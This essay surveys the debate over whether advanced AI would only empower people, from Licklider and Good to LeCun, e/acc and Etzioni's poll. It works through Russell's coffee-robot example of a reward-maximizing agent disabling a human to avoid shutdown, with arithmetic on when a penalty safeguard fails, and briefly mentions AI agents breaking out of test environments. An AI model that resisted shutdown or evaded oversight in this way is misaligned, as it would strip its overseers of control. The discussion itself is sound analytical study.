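# Accelerationism and the denial of superintelligence: the view that AI only empowers people, and the part played by industry hype and business models

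## What is claimed, and by whom

Many people who want artificial intelligence (AI) built quickly believe it will only ever help people reach their goals. They think even a machine more capable than any human would remain a tool or a servant. Their critics answer that such a machine could escape human control and perhaps kill everyone.

An exchange in March 2025 shows most of what the optimists believe. Bill Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia, was on stage at the company's annual conference with Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and a winner of the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Dally said that AI "is not replacing people, it's basically giving them power tools." *‘We’re Going to Be Their Boss’* (Shibu, 2025) reports that LeCun went much further. He expected people to be in charge of machines smarter than themselves: "We're gonna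 have a staff of superintelligent, beautiful people kind of working for us."

A power tool does nothing until somebody picks it up, whereas an employee takes an instruction, works out how to carry it out, and does it. Someone can be sure that today's software resembles a power tool without knowing whether a superhuman machine would resemble a loyal employee. Dally was also making a separate point about jobs. Augmentation means AI helping a person do a task, and automation means AI doing the task in the person's place. A perfectly obedient machine could still put its owner's employees out of work by automating their tasks.

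### The basic terms

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar. It means AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can do, though definitions differ. *The Compendium*, by Leahy, Alfour and colleagues, which argues that AI could cause human extinction, counts a system as AGI once it can do every task that a human can do on a computer. LeCun dislikes the term because he thinks human intelligence is itself specialized. He prefers "advanced machine intelligence", or AMI, as Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* recorded, and has since named his company AMI Labs.

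Today's chatbots and most AI agents run on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that learn to predict text. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. A system's objective is the quantity that its designers build or train it to maximize or minimize.

The empowerment view is that AI of any strength adds to what people can do and stays under their direction. Accelerationism is the policy position that companies should develop AI as fast as possible, with few legal limits. Some people use the word more narrowly. Marketplace's *For some “AI accelerationists,” the goal is superhuman intelligence ASAP* (2025) uses it for people who want superhuman intelligence as quickly as possible. That would leave out the many people who want fast progress and light rules but have no interest in superintelligence. Effective accelerationism, or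 e/acc, is narrower still. It is an online movement that began in 2022, and its members treat faster technological growth as a moral good.

### Four claims inside the empowerment view

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, told Marketplace that accelerationists share "a notion that AI can't cause large-scale harm." That is an opponent's description. It also runs together at least four beliefs that could lead somebody to such a notion:

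- Superintelligence cannot exist.
- Superintelligence can exist, but it is far off.
- Superintelligence will exist, but it will have no aims of its own.
- Superintelligence may bring dangers, but engineers can remove them as they appear.

To show that superintelligence cannot exist, one would need a fact about minds or computers that no future design could get around. A list of things that current systems do badly is not enough, since next year's systems may do them well. LeCun objects to the term AGI but does not believe superintelligence is impossible, though readers sometimes think he does because he says there is no such thing as AGI. In the LessWrong discussion *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a commenter pointed out that he also expects machines to "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent", which is what most people mean by AGI.

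The belief that superintelligence is far off is a forecast, and supporting it takes a technical account of what present systems lack and a record of how fast they are gaining it. At a summit in India in February 2026, LeCun was asked whether people would build the smartest mind ever known within a lifetime. He answered, "Maybe in the lifetime of some people here, possibly not in mine," according to the transcript published as Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026). His reason was that LLMs have no good world model, the part of an AI system that predicts what will happen next, including what its own actions would cause. At the VivaTech fair in Paris he said that there is "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through LLMs, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. In December 2023, OpenAI researchers had put superintelligence within a decade. New results can overturn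 either forecast, though they could not overturn a proof that superintelligence is impossible. A forecast of when superintelligence will arrive, even a correct one, also does not establish how it would behave, so one can consistently think that it is fifty years away and that it will be lethal.

Whether a superintelligence would have aims of its own is a question about behavior, and the evidence comes from theory and from observing what trained systems do when their instructions conflict with their circumstances. Optimists often reply to the fear of a machine that hates us or wants to dominate us, but Leahy and colleagues fear one that is too powerful to control and reshapes the world "indifferent to our fate". Such a machine would need no malice, and perhaps no aim beyond the one people gave it, because instrumental goals such as gathering resources or avoiding being switched off may help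 a system achieve almost any objective. Showing that AI has no ambitions of its own therefore does not settle much, unless one also shows that it will not do terrible things in pursuing the aims we give it.

A commenter on *The Compendium* made a decent reply to this. He argued that a tiny man can control a giant machine if he is the one in the cockpit, and he saw no reason why a powerful AI should lack a cockpit. He thought that the systems people can build understand the nuances of their commands well enough. The disagreement is over whether power and controllability can grow together. They can in a dump truck, but a dump truck does not plan, so the comparison may not hold for an AI that does.

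LeCun's answer relies less on the nature of machines than on the skill of the people who design them. In a conversation with the AI researcher Andrew Ng about a proposed six-month pause in AI development (*Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*), he found it very unlikely that people would be clever enough to build superintelligence and "not smart enough to design good objectives so that they behave properly". This assumes that engineers can remove dangers as they appear, and LeCun likes to cite jet engines, which people made reliable over decades. The comparison is fair if AI failures are also small enough to survive, visible enough to notice, and far enough apart to fix each one before the next. At a press event in Seoul in October 2026, he argued that AI failures will meet these conditions. He said AI advances gradually and in many separate fields, so no all-powerful system can suddenly appear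 (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). But progress could be gradual and still quick, in which case superintelligence might not be far off and the time for repairs would be short.

### Which of the claims fit together

Some of these beliefs contradict each other, such as the promise that every person will have a staff of superintelligent helpers and the claim that superintelligence is impossible. Others are compatible, but one weakens the argument for the other. For example, accelerationists often argue that each year of delay leads to deaths that advanced AI would have prevented. If superintelligence is many decades away, that argument has to rest on the much smaller benefits of ordinary AI. Those benefits may still be considerable. LeCun told his Indian audience that economists expect AI to add perhaps 0.6% a year to productivity, which he thought was more than it sounds.

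A subtler tension exists between the claim that AI will have no aims of its own and the claim that engineers will fix its dangers. If machines cannot go against their owners, engineers have no disobedience to fix, but if keeping machines obedient takes work, engineers might fail at it. LeCun's position makes most sense if obedience has to be engineered. As Shibu summarized it, people will slowly and steadily design superintelligence so that its only aim is to carry out the tasks they set. This is a prediction about engineers, and someone could doubt it while accepting everything LeCun says about machines.

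The four beliefs also leave open who benefits, because an obedient system obeys whoever runs it. LeCun told the summit that whether everyone shares in the gains is a political question, and in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* he called the concentration of power in proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else."

### Who holds what

Journalists and opponents regularly put four sorts of people together who disagree about a great deal.

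The best-known proponents are accelerationists who expect AI to serve people. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen considers himself an accelerationist. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), a guide to the factions from the public-radio outlet TPR, lists him with his business partner Ben Horowitz, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman. It also names Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang as a leading opponent of a slowdown. People in this camp look forward to benefits for humans, such as new medicines, higher living standards and machines that take over dangerous work. Some, whom the guide calls the tech right, especially want the United States to stay ahead of China.

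Other accelerationists accept that AI may succeed us. The founder of e/acc, who posted as "Beff Jezos", described himself as "post-humanist" and thought that intelligence would have to move into non-biological forms to spread to the stars, according to Justen in *A guide to the AI tribes*. Justen works for a journalism center that takes money from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, as he discloses. A defender in the LessWrong discussion *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* noted that Jezos expects no massacre, since he would consider a world with less consciousness worse. Still, a person who hopes that minds of some kind will fill the galaxy has little reason to insist that humans stay in charge of them, which was central to LeCun's picture. There may not be many such people. *What is up with e/acc* questions whether the movement has more than a few notable members,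 and Justen thinks that fewer people use the label than at its peak in 2024. Andreessen and others spread a milder version, and the label is applied to them too. The radio guide uses "effective accelerationists" for aggressive optimists in general.

Some researchers doubt that superintelligence is coming but still want AI regulated. A leading figure among them is Timnit Gebru, who studied bias in AI systems at Google until the company fired her in 2020. In Justen's account, this camp distrusts unregulated AI as much as the safety advocates do, but asks why speculative disasters should get attention when present harms do not. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold similar views. They regard AI as transformative but "normal", as electricity was, and reject the idea that superintelligence is impending. LeCun has recommended an article of theirs on the flaws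 in arguments for existential risk, though agreeing with him about those flaws evidently does not make a person an accelerationist.

Company leaders who predict superintelligence and promise that it will empower everyone form another group. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote in September 2024 that each person would one day have a "personal AI team", which is much like the brilliant staff LeCun describes, though Altman expects it much sooner. Altman has also signed a public statement that AI poses a risk of extinction, as has Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Less than a year before Altman wrote about personal AI teams, OpenAI's own researchers had described overseeing AI much smarter than people as an unsolved problem and "a core challenge". Brockman belongs both in this group and among the accelerationists, so the categories overlap.

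Some critics accuse company leaders of talking up dangerous superintelligence to make their products look powerful, as LeCun did in Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026). Accelerationists tend to say the leaders' aim is to bring in rules that would crush smaller rivals. Other critics say the talk of empowerment is itself a sales pitch. In this spirit, Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* dismisses e/acc as a "thin philosophical veneer" on the industry's old impulses.

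### Where LeCun stands

LeCun does not belong to any one camp. Unlike people who think the idea of superintelligence is confused, he expects it to arrive, though later than Altman does and by a route other than LLMs. Unlike Beff Jezos, he wants humans to stay in charge. On policy he is close to Andreessen. His posts collected on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, are mostly from November 2023. In them he says that regulating AI research and development would be neither effective nor useful. He also signed a letter urging President Biden to protect open-source AI. Since leaving Meta he has also led a company built on the bet that LLMs are not enough.

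Others have called LeCun an accelerationist. The news agency AFP did so in effect in a September 2026 guide to the camps, which eNCA ran as *Doomers and boosters* (2026). The Africanews version (2026) lists him last, after Andreessen, Sacks and Huang, under the heading "Build, build, build". A speaker in the Canadian Parliament called effective accelerationism the "mantra" of Andreessen and LeCun, meaning that the industry should be left to regulate itself (openparliament.ca, *On effective accelerationism, would you say yes or no?*). That description fits LeCun roughly at best, since in Seoul he made the safety of AI conditional on proper safety standards.

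LeCun seems never to have said directly whether he is an accelerationist. The closest he came was in late 2023, when somebody half-jokingly proposed an "AI Centrist Party". Its members would hold that exponentially improving AI is not around the corner, that LLMs are nonetheless a massive step, and that worrying about AI risk is reasonable. They would also agree not to repost Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist who has argued for two decades that powerful AI would wipe out humanity. LeCun replied, "Not a bad set of tenets." This is thin evidence, but it suggests that he thinks of himself as a moderate. "Accelerationist" is a reasonable description of his policy, but it shouldn't be read as his own term or as a sign that he belongs to e/acc.

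### The word "denial"

The word "denial" comes from critics of this view. Most people who use it expect superintelligence, fear it, and think the evidence is good enough that a well-informed person who disagrees must be refusing to look at it. Some also suspect bad faith, but that suspicion is disputed even on LessWrong, where fear of AI is common. One commenter there considered the idea that LeCun was waging a "deliberate infowar in service of accelerationism" and judged it mostly wrong.

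People accused of denial object that there is nothing to deny. LeCun wrote in 2023 that there was not "a shred of evidence" that AI changes the nature of safety, and he attributed the fear to science fiction. When somebody praised "determinate optimists" for believing in solutions and building them, he answered "Exactly." In October 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments, he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the incidents were "totally preventable" and that the agents had done exactly what people asked of them. A critic could agree with all of that and be more worried, because many critics fear a machine that does exactly what people ask by means they did not foresee.

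## Helper or successor: the idea from 1960 to 2018

By 1965 people had described advanced AI both as a helper and as a successor, though computers could then do almost nothing that either role required. The best-known early advocate of the helper view was the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who later ran the Pentagon office that funded much of early computer science. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) compared the partnership he hoped for to that between the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The insect's larva lives and feeds inside the tree, the tree cannot reproduce without the insect, and both benefit.

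As evidence, Licklider used a record he had kept of his own working hours in 1957. About 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He looked things up, plotted graphs and converted other people's figures. Once he spent several hours making six sets of measurements comparable, then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate. Still, machines could do most of this work better than he could, so he proposed that people should set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between.

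Licklider also saw that people could end up helping the machines, which he did not count as symbiosis. In some large computer systems, engineers had automated everything they could and left the rest to people, so that "the men who remain are there more to help than to be helped."

### How long the partnership would last

In the summary of his paper, Licklider seemed to promise that people would stay in charge. Later in the paper he repeated that they would set the goals and supply the motivations, but added "at least in the early years." He thought symbiosis was "probably not the ultimate paradigm", and that machines might well eventually outdo the human brain at most of what people then thought only it could do. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily useful thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider allowed five years for developing the partnership,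 which left fifteen for using it. "The 15 may be 10 or 500," he wrote, and he expected those years to be intellectually the most exciting in human history.

Licklider seems to have seen partnership as a stage, probably a long one, before machines took over most thinking, and he left open who would set the goals after that. He therefore gives the empowerment view less support than his fig tree suggests. His concession could be read as diplomacy, since he introduced it as a way to avoid an argument with "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence", and he didn't need to win that argument to pursue better interactive computers. But the word "other" puts him among the enthusiasts, and he backed the concession with examples, such as a program that proved geometry theorems at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students and made similar mistakes.

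Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who later invented the computer mouse, focused on the human user. His *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) set out a research program for the US Air Force. He reasoned that people affect the world only through limited motor channels, using information from limited senses, and that he could look for improvements by studying how they reach their present level of effectiveness. In the version he published the next year, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), he defined augmentation as an increase in a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for his needs, and solve it. A machine that delivers correct solutions nobody understands would meet only part of this definition.

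### Good's last invention

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked on German codes with Alan Turing during the war, suggested starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard (Good, 1962). He thought that, at many times the expense, people could probably build the equal of a human baby, and for a little more, the equal of the baby Newton or better. They could then educate it, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine.

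His fuller version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), contains the argument that most later writers on superintelligence start from. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

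Good's claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow is too strong. His premises establish that the machine could improve on human designs. An explosion also requires each improvement to make the next one easy enough to find. If every gain takes much more work than the last, progress could level off. The docility condition is a larger gap, because Good assumed that the machine would help solve the problem of controlling it.

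Even so, he did not want to wait. *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, on organism.earth, includes the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Accelerationists could agree with that sentence as written, and AI safety campaigners with his condition about control.

### Why researchers learned to play down forecasts

Other forecasts from the period included dates, and those dates passed. By the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI grants, and it asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, for an independent opinion. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and comments from four scientists.

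Lighthill found respectable work in practical automation and in computer models of the brain, though less than people had hoped. He was much harsher about robots and general problem-solving programs, which were supposed to unite AI as a single field. He thought the main obstacle was the "combinatorial explosion". As a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine its items grows so fast that extra computing power soon makes little difference. Programs succeeded only when people had built in a great deal of knowledge about one narrow subject. Governments had spent enormous sums on machine translation, with very little result.

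Despite this record, able scientists were still sending Lighthill letters with new predictions. They wrote that an all-purpose intelligence with a human-scale store of knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill suggested comparing earlier predictions with results before believing the new ones.

The overview printed with the report describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders, which lasted almost a decade. *What is science for?* (2020), a historical study of the affair, notes that people have long treated Lighthill's criticisms as a major cause of the slowdown that followed, an "AI winter". Another AI winter came in the late 1980s and early 1990s, after expectations had again been high.

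These collapses affected both what researchers believed and what they thought it wise to say. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, examined both effects in *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018). He concluded that some AI researchers seemed to profess doubt about superintelligence to protect their field's reputation and funding. They also had an honest reason for doubt, since human-level AI had turned out to be far harder than their teachers expected. A researcher could have both reasons and be unable to say which one explained their doubt. Baum thought the protective motive had weakened by 2018, because AI had real achievements by then and its researchers could easily find jobs. People who remembered the earlier collapses might still feel it.

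Lighthill was right to distrust the letters about the 1980s, but he also wrote that the recognition of handwritten characters "appears completely out of reach". Less than twenty years later, Yann LeCun became known for neural networks that read handwritten digits.

### The replies to Bostrom

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the problem Good had raised in his remark about docility. Bostrom argued that a machine much more intelligent than its makers could do unlimited damage, and that people should start working on the danger well before such a machine exists. Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking also gave public warnings. Several well-known figures in AI and technology thought these warnings were mistaken, for different reasons.

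Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, answered Musk and Hawking that December. The University of Washington's *It’s Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes his main point, that the dystopian vision "equates intelligence with autonomy". He thought AI was no more likely to start acting for its own purposes than a calculator was to start making its own calculations. The university's list of his articles from that year includes "AI Won't Exterminate Us — it Will Empower Us", whose title states the empowerment view. According to Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had set up Etzioni's institute partly to counter alarming messages about AI.

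Etzioni's distinction between intelligence and autonomy is sound. A program can play chess brilliantly yet do nothing until somebody starts a game, and LeCun later defended a similar distinction with an argument from evolution. But engineers can add autonomy to an intelligent program, and they have a commercial reason to do so, since an assistant that needs no supervision is worth more than one that does. Etzioni also pointed out, correctly, that no program in 2014 could pass a fourth-grade science test. That supports a claim about when advanced AI would arrive, but it doesn't strengthen his claim about autonomy.

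Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, based his argument almost entirely on how far off the danger was. He said he didn't worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. In the fullest version, an interview reposted by Ciencia en Canoa (2015), he said he hoped people would colonize Mars within hundreds of years, but nobody had set foot there yet, "so how can we productively worry about this problem now?" He granted that a computer might turn evil one day, through some technology nobody had heard of. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reports that he didn't object to committees on the subject as long as he didn't have to sit on one.

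Ng's argument about how to spend attention is good if the problem is centuries away and early work on it would be useless. Both conditions are doubtful. Overpopulation grows slowly and visibly, so Martian settlers would have generations to respond, whereas Good's intelligence explosion might leave little time. Ng's forecast also now looks too distant, since even LeCun thinks some people alive today may see superintelligence.

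Ng was not optimistic about jobs, however. He expected AI to replace workers within a couple of years and suggested a basic income, or paying people to study. In 2017 he told an audience at Stanford that talk of evil AI was helping to "whitewash" job displacement, which he thought Silicon Valley needed to own up to (Lynch, 2017).

Mark Zuckerberg's quarrel with Musk in July 2017 was less careful and got more attention. Musk had told American state governors that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization". Zuckerberg said in a Facebook live broadcast that people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" were being "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited". Vanian (2017) observed in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again* that AI had become fundamental to both men's businesses.

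Musk and Zuckerberg traded insults, but their arguments addressed different questions. Musk had given the example of a hedge fund that tells its AI only to maximize the value of a portfolio. In pursuing that goal, the AI might bet against consumer companies, buy shares in defense companies, and start a war. Zuckerberg argued from AI's benefits. IBTimes UK's *Billionaire bun fight* quotes him as saying, "If you're arguing against AI you're arguing against safer cars". Safer cars are a good reason to develop AI for driving, but they aren't evidence about what the hedge fund's AI would do.

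The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker went further than any of these. He wrote that, as far as he knew, "there are no projects to build an AGI", because the idea was commercially dubious and "barely coherent". Baum answered him in a companion paper, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018). A survey had found 45 such projects, one of them at Harvard. Google had paid £400 million for DeepMind, and donors had pledged $1 billion to OpenAI. Pinker was therefore wrong that nobody was trying to build an AGI. Baum also treated the charge of incoherence as plainly false, citing a journal and a professional society devoted to AGI, but their existence doesn't show that the idea is coherent. Pinker had a stronger case on this point, since researchers still disagree about what the term means.

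### Etzioni's poll

Etzioni tried to settle part of the argument by asking experts. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, whom it honors for long and significant contributions to the field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the survey contained Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and a single question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty Fellows (41 percent) replied.

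| Answer | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", which let him count 92.5 percent of the replies as support for his view. His article appeared under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

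The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that Etzioni's poll had not asked about any threat. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, while regarding superintelligence as a serious danger. Their article *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* points out that Bostrom's book does not depend on an early date, and that Bostrom himself thought experts put too little weight on late ones. Bostrom had also surveyed the hundred most-cited AI researchers about harm, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. Dafoe and Russell added that by Etzioni's logic people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

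They were right about the poll. Its largest category grouped someone who expected superintelligence in 2042 with someone who expected it in 2500, so the poll could not distinguish Russell's view from Ng's. Three quarters of those who replied thought superintelligence would come eventually, which doesn't support the view that it is impossible. The poll does show that few of them expected it soon, although the 59 percent of Fellows who did not reply might have answered differently.

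Dafoe and Russell's historical argument was less convincing. They recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. But Lighthill's correspondents had been just as wrong in the other direction, by expecting too much. Dafoe and Russell's better point was that a machine could do harm without malice, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener had described in 1960, the year of Licklider's paper.

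In his reply, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he maintained that claims about the risk of AI should rest on data.

### Honest doubt and useful doubt

Companies, meanwhile, had found that Engelbart's idea helped them sell products. IBM marketed Watson, which had beaten two champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, to hospitals and other businesses as "augmented intelligence". A hospital can buy an aid for its doctors without first persuading them to accept being replaced. The phrase may also have been accurate, because doctors still made the decisions. But IBM had a financial reason to use the phrase whether or not it was accurate, so its choice of words is weak evidence of anything beyond its marketing.

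Baum tried to deal with that difficulty in a 2018 paper. He distinguished intellectual skepticism, which seeks a better understanding of a question, from politicized skepticism, which is public doubt voiced for some other purpose. A statement can be both. His model for politicized skepticism was the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s promoted the idea that the science linking smoking to cancer was unsettled and that governments should therefore not regulate cigarettes. Other industries later did the same over acid rain, global warming and toxic chemicals. The industries wanted to influence officials and the public, and cared little whether they persuaded scientists.

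Baum found only hints of this in the case of superintelligence. Besides the academics protecting their field, he mentioned public intellectuals such as Pinker, who might have fitted AI into a story of human progress he already believed. He also mentioned executives who doubted the danger, including Zuckerberg and Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company, Alphabet. One observer had guessed that Zuckerberg wanted people to see software as friendly and tame while Facebook was under pressure over fake news, but Baum thought this might be conjecture.

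The best evidence against a campaign was that only two of the 45 AGI projects dismissed concerns about the technology's risks. This evidence is limited because a project that had said nothing about risk would presumably not count as dismissive, and because a company can contradict its own researchers. ExxonMobil's scientists, for example, confirmed the science of climate change while the company's publicity cast doubt on it.

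Baum did not take a side on whether the skeptics were right. He allowed that politicized skepticism could do some good if it prevented regulations that would have backfired. His conditions are a test of motive and influence, and can be used as a checklist for later events, including the lobbying over AI laws that began in earnest in 2023. The conditions on experts, evidence and media concern how well a campaign would work.

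| What to look for | How things stood in 2018 |
|---|---|
| AI that might lead to superintelligence is profitable, and proposed rules threaten the profits | Large companies were working toward AGI, but nobody knew how much money it would make |
| The people in charge oppose regulation on principle | In a survey of 600 technology entrepreneurs, most held liberal views but tended to oppose government regulation |
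| Companies pay to spread doubt, through advertising, think tanks or academic research | Skeptics ran no advertising campaigns about superintelligence; critics had accused technology companies of buying influence over research on other regulations, and some of the accusations were in dispute |
| Skeptics address officials and the public more than other researchers | Much of the debate took place in academic journals |
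| Skeptics attack their opponents' character and do not apologize | Etzioni printed one insult and apologized for it |
| A company's public doubts contradict its own researchers | Leaders at Facebook and Alphabet voiced doubts; 2 of 45 AGI projects dismissed the risks |
| The experts best placed to judge the danger also build the technology | Already true, as if tobacco farmers had studied lung cancer |
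| The evidence stays inconclusive | Already true, since nobody can safely test a superintelligence that might be catastrophic |
| The companies control channels through which people get their information | Already true of Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Baidu |

Baum also saw that a company might try to avoid regulation in the opposite way, by expressing concern about superintelligence to look responsible, much as polluting firms advertise their care for the environment. Some people already suspected AI technologists of doing this.

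## Whether a machine would seek power: the 2019 argument and its later tests

Etzioni had separated intelligence from autonomy in 2014 but did not explain why people confuse them so readily. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador offered an explanation in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a short Scientific American article published on September 26, 2019. Humans descend from often violent primates, among whom intelligence helped an individual gain rank and leave offspring, so people expect any intelligent being to want power. LeCun and Zador thought this expectation was mistaken because intelligence is an adaptation, like claws or the ability to fly, and "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do."

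LeCun and Zador traced the will to survive to natural selection, which wired it into even the simplest organisms. Machines never went through natural selection, they argued, so people can choose what goals a machine's intelligence serves. As evidence, they cited the behavior of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies, and female orangutans do not seek dominance, but males of both species fight over it. LeCun and Zador took this as a sign that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

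They did expect AI to cause harm. They thought people would almost certainly turn it into weapons, and that it could destroy jobs and widen inequality. They thought superintelligent robots might even fight a third world war, but under human command.

This is a good answer to anyone who infers from human history that intelligent beings must want to rule. But it removes one source of a survival drive without showing that there are no others. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on natural selection and AI, points out that the argument oddly implies people might have to fear an evolved intelligence from a distant galaxy, but never one they built themselves.

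The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has suggested that competition between developers already subjects AI systems to a kind of natural selection, which could make them selfish. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replies in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)* that AI development is more like breeding domestic animals, because people decide which systems to keep and they prefer friendly, obedient ones. Breeding seems closer to how companies work today. But breeders can select only for behavior they see, so the comparison is less reassuring if a system behaves differently when nobody is checking.

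### The coffee robot

LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where several leading AI researchers argued about it in the comments. Ben Pace copied the exchange into *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Elliot Olds, a commenter, objected first that the people most worried about AI do not base their argument on instincts. Olds argued that an AI with the goal of making money on the stock market would resist shutdown because it makes no money while it is off.

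Stuart Russell put the objection in mathematical form. He used a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. In his example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off before it finishes, and the robot has a button that disables the human. Russell pointed out that the best plan then includes pressing the button, however small the chance of interference, even though the robot has no hatred or survival instinct.

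Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the human switches the robot off with probability 0.01. Leaving the human alone is then worth 0.99 on average, while disabling the human is worth 1. A machine that only maximizes its reward will disable the human, even though the gain is only 0.01.

LeCun replied that he understood the argument but that it belonged in "a fantasy world", for the reason he later gave Andrew Ng: people able to build superintelligence would not be foolish about its objectives. He had five answers:

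- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to preserve itself, and people can turn it off.
- Designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms.
- They would have to be incompetent not to include a way of adding new terms when unforeseen bad behavior appears.
- Even the most intelligent machine is physically vulnerable, just as a virus can kill a person who is infinitely more intelligent.
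- A second machine, built only to neutralize the first, would win every time if it had similar computing power, because specialized machines beat general ones.

The point about delivery holds for the coffee robot but not for Olds's stock trader, whose job never ends. The safeguard term matters more, and it is easy to add to the example by making the robot lose 0.05 whenever it disables a human.

| Chance that the human switches the robot off | Value of leaving the human alone | Value of disabling, no safeguard | Value of disabling, penalty of 0.05 |
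|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The robot disables the human whenever the probability of interference, p, is larger than the penalty, c. The safeguard therefore works when p is 1 percent, and the robot leaves the human alone, but it fails when p is 10 percent.

Russell can conclude from this that a machine can resist without having an instinct to do so, and that a safeguard that passes every test in a quiet office may fail in a busier one. LeCun can reply that the designers should have chosen a bigger penalty. Since p cannot exceed 1, any penalty above 1 makes this robot safe at every probability, so his comparison with a car that has no brakes looks fair.

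The penalty is harder to set when the task is worth more than fetching coffee. If success is worth V, the chance of interference is p and the penalty is c, the robot disables the human whenever p times V exceeds c. With a 1 percent chance of interference and a task worth 1,000, the robot's expected loss is 10, so a penalty of 5 no longer restrains it. Designers therefore need to estimate the largest value the robot will ever place on a task. They also have to name everything they want to forbid, because a penalty for disabling humans doesn't stop the robot from locking the door.

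Zador made a different objection, that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. In the example, if an attack has a 5 percent chance of ending in failure, disabling the human is worth only 0.95, the same as with the penalty. But this protection depends on the robot being weak, so it would shrink as machines became more capable. Zador added that an all-powerful robot would have endless other ways to survive, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody can switch off.

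### Facebook's objective

Another AI researcher, Francesca Rossi, asked why anyone would build a machine that did not share human values. Russell said that people do it all the time, citing, among other examples, the software that picks social media posts to maximize clicks. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and stopped using time spent in the app about two years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, because Facebook's engineers had given the wrong objective to a platform that was not very intelligent but was powerful because of its enormous audience.

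LeCun considered the story unremarkable, like the early faults of jetliners and cars. The case seems to support both men. Facebook's engineers were not stupid, yet they gave a powerful system a bad objective. They also corrected that objective, as LeCun would expect.

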